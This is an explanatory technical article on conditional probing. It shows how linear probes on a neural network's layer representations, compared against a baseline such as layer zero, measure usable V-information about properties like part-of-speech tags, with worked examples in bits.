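# Conditional probing: measuring what a representation adds beyond a baseline

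## Probes, baselines and usable information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers a neural network computes internally when it processes the input. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, those numbers presumably contain information about the property. Researchers also train one probe per layer to try to find where in the network that information is.

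Conditional probing refines this method by measuring what a network's internal state adds to a prediction when the probe already has a far simpler source of information, called the baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Conditional probing* because much of what a probe extracts from a network is often available from such a baseline, usually the word's identity alone.

The field's standard example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels every word in a text as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. Tagging requires some context because the same word can have different tags. In "the band will record a new record", the first "record" is a verb and the second is a noun. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give six different tags for the word "back".

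### What goes into a probe and what comes out

A language model turns a sentence into a list of vectors, one for each token (each occurrence of a word), in stages called layers. Layer zero is in effect a lookup table with one fixed vector per word type (each entry in the vocabulary), so the two occurrences of "record" start with identical vectors. Every later layer recomputes each token's vector from the layer below, using the surrounding words as well, so the two vectors then differ. ELMo, an early model of this kind, has two of these contextual layers above layer zero, and the later RoBERTa-base has twelve. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) is a study of the contrast between fixed and contextual vectors.

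In the usual notation, X is the input sentence, φ(X) is the representation (the vector that a chosen layer computes for one of the sentence's tokens), and Y is the property that the probe has to predict. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a procedure with two models, a network and a probe. The network is already trained on its own task, such as predicting missing words, and its weights stay fixed. The researcher runs sentences with hand-annotated tags through the network, stores φ(X) for every token at one layer, trains the probe to predict Y from φ(X), and scores it on a separate set of sentences. The researcher then repeats these steps for the next layer.

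The probe outputs a probability for each possible tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the simplest common version, a linear probe, as softmax(Aφ(X) + b). The matrix A and the vector b turn the representation φ(X) into one score per tag, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With 17 tags and representations of 768 numbers, the probe has 17 × 768 + 17 = 13,073 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the network itself.

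Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, chose linear probes because a probe of limited capacity can only pick up information that is easy to extract. Hewitt and Liang point out that an expressive enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the input, so its success would reflect the probe's own learning at least as much as the network's.

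### Why a raw score means little

Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be determined from the number alone. As an accuracy on English part-of-speech tagging, it would be low. A program that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data gets about 92% right, and human annotators and the best systems get about 97%. The simple program does well because most words have one tag or strongly favour one. Jurafsky and Martin report that 85–86% of word types in two standard corpora only ever take one tag. The ambiguous types include some very common words and account for 55–67% of running text, but many of them usually take one particular tag ("a" is nearly always a determiner and only occasionally the name of a letter).

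A probe can therefore score well while extracting little more than the word's identity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates this with "walk": the probe learns to pair the word's vector with the tag "verb" and need not use the word's role in the sentence. Word identity alone can give high accuracy. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of tagged English, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors, reached 90.49% accuracy, compared with 97.26% for a probe on ELMo's best layer.

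The usual remedy is subtraction. The researcher chooses a baseline B, trains one probe on φ(X) and another on B, and reports

baselined score = Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B),

where Perf is the performance of the trained probe on held-out data. For ELMo over GloVe the baselined score is 6.77 points, which gives a much soberer picture than 97.26. Layer zero is a natural choice of B, since it is the network's own context-free account of the word, and Tenney and colleagues use it in this way as a "lexical baseline" for several models.

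Other choices of B lead to other conclusions. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, reported tagging accuracy in points above a most-frequent-tag baseline, an early use of baselined scores. They also probed an untrained network with random weights, which came within 3 points of their best trained model. They guessed that the probe had memorised which neighbouring words go with which tags, and two further tests supported this. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network fell below even the most-frequent-tag baseline, and probes identified neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. So a small margin over an untrained network need not mean that training taught the model little about syntax.

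Hewitt and Liang's control tasks discount word identity differently, by using random labels. Conditional probing still subtracts the baseline probe's score, but it gives the other probe both the baseline B and the representation φ(X).

### Log loss in bits

Accuracy is a rather blunt choice for Perf because it registers only whether the probe's top-ranked tag is correct. A probe that gives the right tag a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Log loss distinguishes the two. For each token, it is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag, measured in bits. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.25 gives 2 bits, 0.99 gives about 0.014 bits, and 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. The probe's log loss is the average over the held-out tokens, and lower is better.

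Accuracy and log loss can diverge considerably. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) trained four language models for ten passes over the data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On held-out examples, the models became less certain of the right answers long before their accuracy began to fall. By the tenth pass, accuracy was only slightly below its peak, but log loss was at its worst.

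A probe with no input can do no better than output the overall frequencies of the tags, and its log loss is then the entropy of the tags. Sixteen equally common tags would give 4 bits. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reported an entropy of 3.61 bits for English. They then measured how many bits remained after a deep, non-linear probe received one of three inputs: the word's identity, its vector from fastText (another set of context-free word vectors), or its vector in context from a multilingual version of BERT, the model RoBERTa is based on. The last column of the table gives BERT's baselined score with fastText as B, so a positive number means BERT left fewer bits unexplained than fastText did.

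| Language | No input | Word identity | fastText | BERT | BERT over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

In English, word identity alone removes 2.97 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty, and BERT removes another 0.41. Against fastText, the stronger baseline, BERT's gain shrinks to 0.16 bits, and in Turkish it is negative. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested. They attribute the negative gains to the limits of training on finite data. With perfect probes the gain could not be negative, because a BERT vector in principle determines which word it represents, and so contains all the information that the word's identity does.

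### Information that a limited predictor can use

The appeal to perfect probes raises the question of what probing is supposed to estimate. Pimentel and colleagues argued that it is mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This measure assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same Shannon information about the message's topic, because such a predictor could break the cipher first. No computation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y (the data processing inequality), and a reversible computation cannot reduce it. Pimentel and colleagues showed that BERT's computation is reversible if no two tokens in different contexts receive exactly the same vector, a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers. Any contextual layer that meets this condition carries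 as much information about the tags as the sentence does, and so would a scheme that gave every sentence its own arbitrary serial number. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that perfect probes could yield insights only about language, not about representations, and called for a rigorous account of how easily information can be extracted. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate.

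Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had by then worked out an alternative that begins by limiting the predictor. Let V be a set of functions, each of which takes an observation r and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y. In probing, V is the family of probes that training can choose from, such as all linear probes. Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V, called optional ignorance, which requires that for any distribution a function in V can return, V also contains a function that returns that distribution for every input. Linear probes satisfy it because training can set the matrix A to zero, so that the prediction depends only on b.

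The V-entropy of Y given R is the lowest expected log loss that functions in V can reach when they predict Y from R:

H_V(Y|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](y)].

Here "inf" is the infimum, the lowest value that the functions in V attain or come arbitrarily close to, and E is the average over the true distribution of R and Y. Write H_V(Y) for the same quantity when the functions receive only an empty placeholder in place of r. The V-information from R to Y is the drop from one to the other:

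I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance guarantees that V includes functions that ignore R, and it is zero when R and Y are independent. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Direction matters because, for a limited predictor, Y may be easy to predict from R while R is very hard to predict from Y. Modern cryptography relies on this asymmetry.

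A small example shows how V-information differs from Shannon information. Let R be the results of two fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y be whether the flips agree. R determines Y, so the Shannon information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two numbers separates agreement from disagreement, so the best linear probe always assigns probability one half to each outcome. Its log loss is 1 bit, the same as without R, so the V-information for linear probes is zero. Suppose a layer adds a third number, which is 1 when the flips agree and 0 otherwise. The Shannon information is still 1 bit, because the third number follows from the first two, but the V-information rises to 1 bit.

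Computation can thus create V-information, though it can never create Shannon information. Xu and colleagues note that when V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, encrypted text has almost no V-information about a label and the decrypted text has more. For linear probes, V-information cannot exceed Shannon information. The vector b can match any set of tag frequencies arbitrarily closely, so H_V(Y) equals the ordinary entropy, and no linear probe can beat the ideal predictor given R. A layer can therefore make information available to a linear probe only if the input already contained it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite situation, in which a representation has high total information about Y but little that is linearly usable, because it encodes Y in a highly non-linear form.

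The result therefore depends on the probe family V, and researchers disagree about whether that is a defect. Pimentel and colleagues argued that one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because any weaker one underestimates the mutual information. That follows if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but V-information is defined relative to a family, so enlarging the family changes the quantity being measured. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, a blog post on the 2021 paper, treats the choice of family as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property. On that view, a more constrained family gives a more interesting hypothesis, and success with it is more informative.

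Estimating V-information requires little beyond ordinary probing. Ethayarajh and colleagues train one model on the real inputs and another on empty ones, compute the log loss of each on held-out data, and subtract. The answer comes in bits whatever the task, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) counts this common scale as the main strength of the framework. The baselined score fits in directly. With the negative of log loss as Perf, Hewitt and colleagues show, it estimates

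I_V(φ(X) → Y) − I_V(B → Y) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|φ(X)),

where H_V(Y) has cancelled, so that two probes suffice. Each V-information on the left is zero or more, but their difference can take either sign, and a negative difference is quite compatible with φ(X) holding something about Y that B lacks.

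## How conditional probing works, with a worked example

Hewitt and colleagues use a thought experiment about part-of-speech tags to show how a representation can add information to a baseline and still score below it. The baseline B is the word's identity, and the representation φ(X) encodes only the tags that word identity gets wrong, such as the verb tag on a word that is usually a noun. These exceptions are rare, so a probe on φ(X) alone scores far below a probe on B. φ(X) encodes the tag in every case where a tagger needs context, yet its baselined score is negative, which would normally suggest that it contains less about part of speech than word identity does.

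In the blog post, Hewitt illustrates this with a sentence that contains "record" as both a noun and a verb, and a hypothetical representation that is a vector of zeros wherever a word has its most common tag. A probe on word identity tags 75% of the words correctly, because it can't get both occurrences of "record" right. A probe on the representation alone gets 25%, so the baselined score is −50 points. A probe on both gets every word right, 25 points above the baseline. The 25% counts every zero vector as an error, but a trained probe would give them all the same tag and would sometimes be right. The baselined score would then be less extreme, but usually still negative.

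### Two probes and a subtraction

The researcher first chooses the property Y, the representation φ(X), the baseline B and the probe family V. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, φ(X) came from one layer of ELMo or RoBERTa, B was layer zero of the same network, and V was the set of linear probes.

The researcher then trains two probes from V on the same labelled tokens. The input to one is [B; φ(X)], the concatenation of the two vectors, meaning the numbers in B followed by the numbers in φ(X). The input to the other is [B; 0], with zeros in the places where φ(X) would go. The last step is to score both probes on held-out tokens and subtract:

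conditional score = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Both probes receive B, so φ(X)'s measured contribution doesn't depend on whether it repeats or omits information that B already provides. To study RoBERTa-base's twelve contextual layers, a researcher trains the probe on [B; 0] once and a new probe on [B; φ(X)] for each layer.

The zeros keep the two probes the same shape. For RoBERTa-base each half of the input has 768 numbers, so with 17 tags either probe has 17 × 1,536 + 17 = 26,129 parameters. Any other constant would serve as well as zero. A linear probe on the concatenation computes its tag scores as

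A_B b + A_φ φ(x) + c,

where b is the token's baseline vector, A_B and A_φ are the two halves of the weight matrix, and c is a vector of offsets. If a fixed vector a replaces φ(x), then A_φ a is the same for every token, and training can absorb it into c. The probe can therefore compute the same functions whatever a is, and a tells it nothing about the tag. Hewitt and colleagues note that one can also leave the placeholder out and train a probe on B alone, which is how Hewitt's post describes the method. For other probe families the same reasoning requires that the probe be able to ignore any part of its input.

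Extra width alone does not raise the score much. When Hewitt and colleagues trained a probe on two copies of RoBERTa's layer zero, its log loss on the 17 coarse tags was 0.335 bits, compared with 0.336 for a single copy.

As the formula for the tag scores shows, a linear probe adds the contributions of B and φ(X). Suppose that "record" is a noun in 88% of its occurrences and a verb in the rest. With B alone, the best probe scores "noun" about 2 higher than "verb", which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.88. If φ(X) adds 5 to the score for "verb" in the exceptions, where the word is a verb, "verb" leads by 3 there and gets a probability of 0.95. A zero vector alone gives little information about the correct tag, but together with the word type it implies the word's usual tag. Training can therefore make the lead for "noun" arbitrarily large, provided that the contribution from φ(X)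 grows faster. The added certainty on the ordinary cases improves log loss but not accuracy.

### The example in bits

With a smaller vocabulary, we can work out every quantity by hand. Suppose 45% of the tokens in a corpus are words that are always nouns, 45% are words that are always verbs, and 10% are one ambiguous word that is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. Y is the tag. B is the word type, written as a one-hot vector so that a linear probe can give each word its own weight. φ(X) is a single number, which is 0 for every unambiguous word, +1 when the ambiguous word is a noun, and −1 when it is a verb.

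Nouns and verbs are equally common overall, so a probe without any input has a log loss of 1 bit. The table gives the lowest log loss that linear probes can reach on each group of tokens, and the average weighted by group size, which is the V-entropy.

| Tokens | Share | No input | B | φ(X) | B and φ(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always nouns | 45% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always verbs | 45% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
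| Ambiguous word | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All tokens (V-entropy) | 100% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The word type determines the label for 90% of the tokens and leaves the ambiguous word at even odds, so H_V(Y|B) = 0.1. With φ(X) alone, the probe can label the ambiguous word but cannot tell the always-nouns from the always-verbs, since both have φ(X) = 0. This leaves 90% of the tokens at even odds, so H_V(Y|φ(X)) = 0.9.

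With both inputs, a linear probe can compute t + φ(X), where t depends only on the word type and is +1 for an always-noun, −1 for an always-verb and 0 for the ambiguous word. This sum is +1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. If the probe multiplies the sum by a weight w and converts the result into a probability, its log loss on every token is log₂(1 + e^(−w)). That is 0.45 bits for w = 1, 0.0097 bits for w = 5 and 0.00007 bits for w = 10. The loss approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it at any finite weight. Since V-entropy is an infimum, H_V(Y|B, φ(X)) = 0. The other zeros in the table are limits of the same kind.

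In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear predictor can classify every data point correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound, while the log loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. A real probe trained on the data in this example would therefore end with a very small positive loss.

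The two scores follow from the bottom row of the table:

baselined score = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|φ(X)) = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits

conditional score = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, φ(X)) = 0.1 − 0 = +0.1 bits.

The conditional score of 0.1 bits is the largest possible here, because B leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty to remove. Measured by accuracy, the probe on B gets 95% of the tokens right, the probe on φ(X) gets 55%, and the probe on both gets 100%. The baselined score is therefore 55 − 95 = −40 points, and the conditional score is 100 − 95 = +5 points.

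### Information lost from the baseline

The two scores differ by 0.9 bits, and the difference has a meaning of its own. Both formulas begin with H_V(Y|B), which cancels when one subtracts the baselined score from the conditional score:

conditional score − baselined score = H_V(Y|φ(X)) − H_V(Y|B, φ(X)) = I_V(B → Y | φ(X)).

The right-hand side is a conditional score with B and φ(X) swapped. It measures how much the baseline would still help a probe that already has the representation. If B is layer zero, it estimates the information lost from the baseline, meaning what a probe could use to predict the property at layer zero but can no longer use at the layer in question. In the example, the word type supplies 0.9 bits about the tag (1 − 0.1) and φ(X) retains none of it, so the baselined score subtracts a loss of 0.9 bits that the conditional score leaves out.

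Three other representations of the same corpus make the difference clearer:

| Representation | V-entropy | Baselined score | Conditional score | Lost from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags of the ambiguous word only | 0.9 | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tags of all tokens | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Copy of the word type | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for every token | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The baselined score is −0.8 for the representation that resolves everything the baseline leaves open, hardly better than the −0.9 for one that contains nothing. The conditional score separates these two, but it is +0.1 both for a representation that encodes every tag and for one that encodes only the tags of the ambiguous word. Measuring how much a layer contains in total still requires the score of the probe on φ(X) alone. Training probes on B, on φ(X) and on the two together gives both scores and the loss.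 The three probes must come from the same family, or the difference would also include the effect of changing the family.

The same identity holds for Shannon information, as *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows for a quite different baseline. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear map, plus an offset, within each one. The paper compares what a layer's output vector reveals about an input's class with what the label of the input's region reveals. With the region label as B and the output vector as φ(X), the proof splits the information that the two carry jointly about Y in both possible orders:

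I(Y; B) + I(Y; φ(X) | B) = I(Y; φ(X)) + I(Y; B | φ(X)).

Moving I(Y; B) to the right-hand side gives the identity above. The paper calls the last term "routing loss" and proves that it is positive only when the network sends inputs from different regions to the same output vector even though class frequencies differ between those regions. The tagging example has the same structure, since φ(X) is 0 for both always-nouns and always-verbs.

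In that example the word type is lost completely, because no probe could recover it from a zero. In a real contextual layer, the vector usually still determines the word in principle, but the word is harder for a linear probe to recover.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) derives a version for properties that are numbers rather than labels, using R², the share of a property's variance that a probe explains. If the probe's output is the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½, its log loss (with natural logarithms) is the squared error plus a constant. Without any input, the best prediction is the mean of Y, which has an average squared error of Var(Y). The V-information from φ(X) to Y is therefore Var(Y) × R². After dividing by Var(Y), the conditional score is the gain in R² from adding φ(X) to a probe on B. On the same scale, the loss of information from B is R² for the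 probe on both minus R² for the probe on φ(X), which is zero if φ(X) keeps everything in B that is relevant to Y.

With ideal probes the loss, like any V-information, is never negative, so the baselined score is a lower bound on the conditional score. Garg therefore calls the comparison of separate probes conservative. A clearly positive baselined score implies that φ(X) adds something to B. With finite data the bound can fail slightly. For sentiment in ELMo's first contextual layer, Hewitt and colleagues report a baselined score of 0.18 bits and a conditional score of 0.17 bits.

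Garg also gives an example where the baselined score is negative and the representation does add nothing. Othello-GPT is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Garg trained linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The baseline recorded where the players had placed discs but not the flips. The probe on the baseline reached 76.8% accuracy, the probe on the network's internal state 74.5%, and the probe on both 76.7%. The baselined score is −2.3 points and the conditional score is −0.1, so for these labels and linear probes the internal state adds nothing beyond the placements.

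The phrase "information lost" is somewhat loose, because the term also counts help that B gives only in combination with φ(X). Suppose that Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that B is an unrelated coin flip, also ±1, and that φ(X) is their sum. B alone gives no information about Y. The sum alone determines Y half the time, when it is +2 or −2, and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. Together they determine Y, since a linear probe can subtract B from φ(X). The conditional score is 1 bit and the baselined score is 0.5 bits, so the loss is 0.5 bits, all of which comes from B removing noise from the representation.

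When layers are compared against the same baseline, the baselined score can fall for two reasons. Later layers may contain less of what context adds, or they may make the baseline's information harder to extract. For RoBERTa's last layer and the coarse tags, a probe on that layer alone has a log loss of 0.161 bits, and adding layer zero, the baseline, lowers it to 0.116. The difference, 0.045 bits, is the baseline information that the probe can't extract from the last layer alone.

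## The formal definition and what it guarantees

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for a single input. Conditional probing has two inputs, the baseline B and the representation φ(X), so Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to any number of inputs. The extended definition's most useful guarantee is that the conditional score is never negative when the probes are ideal.

### Known and unknown inputs

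The definition must specify what a function in V does when an input is missing. In Xu and colleagues' version, every function accepts either a real input or a null value, ∅, that represents a missing input. With two inputs, either or both may be missing, so optional ignorance needs three conditions, one for each set of inputs that a probe may have to ignore. With ten inputs, it needs 1,023. Hewitt and colleagues also found the null value unsatisfying because a real probe is a function of vectors and is not defined for ∅.

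Their version does without it. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be all the inputs that a probe might receive. Every function f in V takes a value for each of them and returns a probability distribution over the values of Y. The researcher divides the inputs into a known group C and an unknown group U. The probe receives the true values c of the known group, and at every token the same constant u₀ in place of the unknown group. The V-entropy of Y given C is

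H_V(Y|C) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[c, u₀](y)].

The conditional V-information from an unknown input R is the drop in V-entropy when R joins the known group:

I_V(R → Y | C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C, R).

In conditional probing, C contains only B, R is φ(X), and u₀ is the zero vector in [B; 0]. If C is empty, the formula gives ordinary V-information. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the old and new definitions are equivalent for a single input, since one can convert any family that satisfies one definition into a family that satisfies the other and has the same V-entropies.

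Constants can stand in for missing inputs only if V meets a new form of optional ignorance. For every division of the inputs into C and U, every f in V and every fixed value u of the unknown group, V must also contain a function f′ with

f′[c, u′] = f[c, u] for all c and all u′.

In other words, for any f in V, some function in V ignores the unknown inputs and always predicts what f predicts when they are set to u. The choice of constant therefore makes no difference for any family with this property, just as it made none for linear probes.

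The condition requires one f′ that works for all values of c. Hewitt and colleagues' printed formula lets f′ change with c, which is weaker than their verbal explanation and too weak for their proofs. Suppose Y equals a fair bit B, and φ(X) is an unrelated fair bit. Let V contain every function that ignores both inputs, plus one function that predicts Y correctly when φ(X) is 0 and the opposite when φ(X) is 1. This family satisfies the printed formula because, for any single pair of input values, one of the constant functions matches that function's prediction. But the lowest log loss is zero with 0 in place of φ(X) and 1 bit with the real φ(X), so the conditional score is −1 bit.

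Linear probes and neural networks with a trainable first layer meet the stricter condition. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses conditional V-information to test datasets, counts language models as a predictive family if they are fine-tuned without freezing any parameters. Hewitt and colleagues note that a network with a frozen, randomly chosen first layer fails the condition, because that layer mixes the inputs before any trainable weight can separate them.

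The conditional score can be negative if the probe family cannot ignore an uninformative φ(X). Suppose a probe receives only the sum of its two inputs, Y and B are the same fair coin flip, recorded as +1 or −1, and φ(X) is an unrelated flip recorded in the same way. With 0 in place of φ(X), the sum equals Y and the log loss is zero. With φ(X), the sum is 0 half the time, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y on average. The conditional score is therefore −0.5 bits.

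*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies optional ignorance to scoring written explanations. The score is how much an explanation helps a model predict the answer to a question, given the question. Explanations that merely restate the answer score very well on this measure. On a set of true-or-false questions, they scored 0.673, while human-written explanations scored 0.121. Because a predictive family can ignore any subset of its inputs, one can build a smaller valid family that always ignores the words that give the answer away. With a model that Jiang and colleagues trained to approximate this, the restatements scored 0.038 and the human-written explanations 0.115.

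### Three properties and their proofs

I_V(R → Y | C) is never negative. As with a single input, for every function that receives a constant in place of R, V contains one that makes the same predictions whatever R is, so knowing R cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. This guarantee applies to the best functions in V, so estimates from limited training data can be slightly negative.

The guarantee also concerns the average over all tokens. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that the V-information of a single example can be negative. Suppose "record" is a noun in 88% of its occurrences, and a layer encodes a context in which it is a noun only 40% of the time. When "record" is a noun in that context, the log loss rises from 0.18 bits to 1.32, and the token contributes −1.14 bits to the score. Tokens where the context improves the prediction make up for such losses.

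Independence is the property that the score is zero if R is independent of Y and C taken together. The expected loss of any function is then the average, over the values of R, of its loss with R fixed at each value. Fixing R is the same as replacing it with a constant, so none of these losses can be lower than H_V(Y|C), and neither can their average. The score is therefore at most zero, and by non-negativity it is exactly zero.

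Monotonicity means that a larger family never has a higher V-entropy, because the infimum then covers more functions. The conditional score has no such guarantee, because it is a difference between two V-entropies and a larger family can lower either one by more. In the earlier coin-flip example, suppose the baseline is the two flips and the representation is the third number, which records whether they agree. The representation adds 1 bit for linear probes but nothing for small neural networks, which can work out the agreement from the flips.

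With no limit on V, the conditional score becomes Shannon's conditional mutual information, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also notes. It would then be useless for comparing layers, for the same reason that ordinary mutual information is. If B is the whole sentence, every layer would score zero.

### Adding up gains over several inputs

Hewitt writes the definition for inputs that arrive one after another. Each new input is credited with the drop in V-entropy that it brings, given all the earlier ones, and the drops add up:

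The V-information each representation adds, given the ones before it, sums to the total reduction in V-entropy from using all n representations: I_V(R₁ → Y) + I_V(R₂ → Y | R₁) + … + I_V(Rₙ → Y | R₁, …, Rₙ₋₁) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R₁, …, Rₙ).

The V-entropies between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is the same for every order, but each input's share depends on which inputs came before it.

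The corpus in which 90% of the tokens always take the same tag illustrates this when the representation encodes the tag of every token. If the word type comes first, it gets 0.9 bits and the representation gets the remaining 0.1. If the representation comes first, it gets the whole 1 bit and the word type gets nothing. Neither order describes the representation more accurately.

### Information that needs both inputs

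The conditional score can include information that φ(X) provides only in combination with B, so it is not always the information that is in φ(X) and not in B. Suppose B and φ(X) are independent fair bits and Y is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit alone helps any probe predict Y, because Y is still 1 half the time whatever that bit's value. Together they determine Y. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls this the canonical example of synergistic information, meaning information that only the combination provides.

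A neural network with two hidden units can compute the XOR of b and φ. The first unit computes max(0, b + φ) and the second computes max(0, b + φ − 1). The first minus twice the second is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this by a large enough weight brings the log loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the conditional score is 1 bit. This doesn't contradict the independence property, because φ(X) is independent of Y and of B separately, but not of the pair (Y, B).

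A linear probe does no better than guessing here, because the XOR is the coin-flip example with the labels swapped. The probe gives each pair of bits a score s(b, φ) = αb + βφ + γ in favour of Y = 1. The pairs with Y = 0, (0, 0) and (1, 1), have an average score of m = (α + β)/2 + γ, and so do the pairs with Y = 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Because log loss is a convex function of the score, the average loss is at least what it would be if all four scores were m, which is ½[log₂(1 + e^m) + log₂(1 + e^(−m))]. This bound is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit, the same loss as guessing.

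Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a framework, partial information decomposition, that separates such cases. It divides the Shannon information that two inputs jointly carry about Y into four non-negative parts: redundant information, which both inputs provide; information unique to each of the two; and synergistic information. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, state what this implies for conditioning:

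I(Y; φ(X) | B) = unique to φ(X) + synergistic.

The information in φ(X) alone is the part unique to φ(X) plus the redundant part. By subtraction, the baselined score is the part unique to φ(X) minus the part unique to B, and the information lost from the baseline is the part unique to B plus the synergistic part. The unique information in φ(X) therefore lies between the baselined score and the conditional score.

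Probing can measure the information in B, in φ(X) and in both together, which gives three equations for four unknown parts. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that one part has to be defined before the others can be calculated. Halder and colleagues define the unique information as the lowest conditional information across all joint distributions of Y, B and φ(X) that keep the true joint distribution of Y with B and of Y with φ(X). The relationship between B and φ(X) can otherwise vary. For the XOR, the unique information is zero, because one of these distributions makes all three bits independent.

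The table applies this definition to four cases. In the noisy sum, Y and B are independent coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, and φ(X) is their sum. In the three-bit example, from Halder and colleagues, Y consists of three fair bits. φ(X) contains the first two bits and the XOR of the third with a random bit, and B contains the second bit and that random bit. The tagging case uses the representation that encodes only the ambiguous word's tags. All figures are in bits, and every column except the last assumes an unlimited probe family.

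| Case | Redundant | Unique to B | Unique to φ(X) | Synergistic | Baselined score | Conditional score | Conditional score, linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy sum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Three bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tagging | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Surprisingly, the representation in the last row, which motivates conditional probing, has no unique information under this definition, and its conditional score of 0.1 bits is entirely synergistic. *Quantifying unique information* (2013) motivates the definition with the idea that an input has unique information only if some decision could be made better with it than with the other input. The word type reveals the tag of 90% of the tokens and the representation reveals the tag of 10%, so the word type is always at least as good for decisions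 about the tag alone. The definition ignores the fact that the two reveal the tags of different tokens. That difference matters to a researcher who wants to know what context adds, so the conditional score is more useful here, even if it is not unique information.

The definition also shows that separate probes cannot detect synergy, the information about Y available only from B and φ(X) together. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) observes that the distribution of Y with each input separately does not determine whether there is synergy. A baselined score comes from one probe on B and another on φ(X), so no amount of data would reveal it. A probe on both inputs can, within the limits of its family. Linear probes detect the synergy in the noisy sum, where they only have to subtract B from φ(X), but not in the XOR.

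This limit can matter for tagging. Suppose a layer contains a single number that is 1 when a word has its rarer tag and 0 otherwise. Together with the word type, this flag determines the tag of any word with two possible tags. Suppose also that the corpus consists of two equally common words, "record" (usually a noun) and "walk" (usually a verb), and that each takes its rarer tag 10% of the time. The word type then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the tag, and the flag removes all of it for a probe that can combine it freely with the word type.

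A linear probe on the concatenation has no interaction terms. Its score for "verb" is a number that depends on the word, plus β times the flag, and β is the same for both words. A positive β correctly moves a flagged "record" towards "verb", but it also moves a flagged "walk" towards "verb" when it should be a noun. A negative β wrongly moves a flagged "record" towards "noun". Since the two cases are equally common, the best choice is β = 0, and the conditional score is zero. If words like "record" outnumbered words like "walk", the probe would choose a positive β and recover part of the information. The problem doesn't arise in Hewitt and colleagues' thought experiment, because the representation encodes the exceptional tag itself, so "verb" means the same for every word.

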